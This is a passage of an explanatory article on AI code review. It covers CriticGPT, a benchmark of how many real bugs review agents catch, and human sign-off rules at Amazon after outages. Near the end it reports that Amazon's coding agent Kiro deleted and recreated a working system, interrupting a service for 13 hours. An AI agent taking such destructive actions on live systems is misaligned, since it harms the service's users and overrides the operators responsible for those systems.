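The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison is uneven because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged, but it suggests that a critic can direct people to errors that a single rater missed.

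### How many real bugs review agents find

CriticGPT read short, self-contained answers, while current review agents can search a whole project. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on changes that had introduced bugs into real projects. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private projects at one company.

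In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had found the bug before the project accepted the change, and in the rest somebody found it later. The agent received the change and its description, with no hint that anything was wrong, and listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug. Their judgments agreed closely with human checks on a sample of 40 reviews. Superficial features of code can bias model judges, but matching a finding to a bug report is easier than judging code.

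| Reviewer | Bugs found by people before acceptance | Bugs found by people later | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

The table counts a bug as found if it appears among the agent's first five findings. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $2.97 and took just under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only about five months before Opus 5, so review agents are improving quickly.

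Yang, He and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. People score 50% by design, because the researchers filled half of the benchmark with bugs that people had caught, so that figure doesn't measure human skill. The more useful figure is that the agent found 64.2% of the other half, which were bugs that had got past the original review. Adding those to the half that people caught gives the 82.1%.

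None of this shows how many false alarms a developer would have to read. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. The others could be valid, trivial or wrong. Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, so the scores don't show how an agent reviews a correct change.

Detection was up to 25.5% worse in the private projects. A reader could see the fault from the changed lines alone in 46.1% of the open-source tasks but only 22.8% of the private ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap in detection. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, but they couldn't have seen the private code.

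Agents missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and configuration. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Some agents missed bugs because they trusted a misleading comment or description. For example, an agent that believes `merge` "extends that interval to cover both" has no reason to test a nested booking. Prompts that encouraged agents to explore more raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. A separate security review can raise the share of code that is both secure and working, though at a much higher cost.

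A better review model doesn't necessarily make developers better at reviewing code. In a controlled study that Yang, He and colleagues cite, expert developers who were given model-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to particular parts of the code, so a developer could reasonably read the change before reading the model's comments.

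### Amazon's outages and the supply of reviewers

Organisations that can't test everything tend to require more human approval. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about this and other incidents. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. According to the newspaper, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

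*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the sign-off rule and Amazon's denial that it introduced one. Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reporting doesn't disprove the denial but makes it hard to accept in full. According to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and found that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety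 reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews.

Amazon has the incident records, but it also has an interest in defending tools it builds and sells. Reporters saw only some of the documents. Neither account shows how often AI-written code fails at Amazon. If Amazon is right about the wiki, the mistake was in the advice, and reading the code more carefully might not have prevented that incident.

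Amazon's cloud division had a similar dispute over an incident in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that the division's coding tool, Kiro, had deleted and recreated a working system, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than the AI, but it responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

Coding agents already produce changes faster than people read them, so more review would require more reviewers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests from coding agents have no record of human review. Some of these may be trivial, and people may have read others without commenting, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the agents' code nobody has read. Automated review doesn't necessarily speed up the process. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, also cited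 in the paper, developers acted on many of an automated reviewer's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

Yang, He and colleagues advise teams to put more effort into reviewing complex changes and to give agents the project knowledge they need to work on private code. Teams can also reduce how much people have to read. For example, the rule that merging must not change the busy hours takes one line, and someone who manages meeting rooms could judge it without following the loop in `merge`. That person should also look at a few of the generated bookings, because an agent that wrote the tests might have generated only one-hour meetings.
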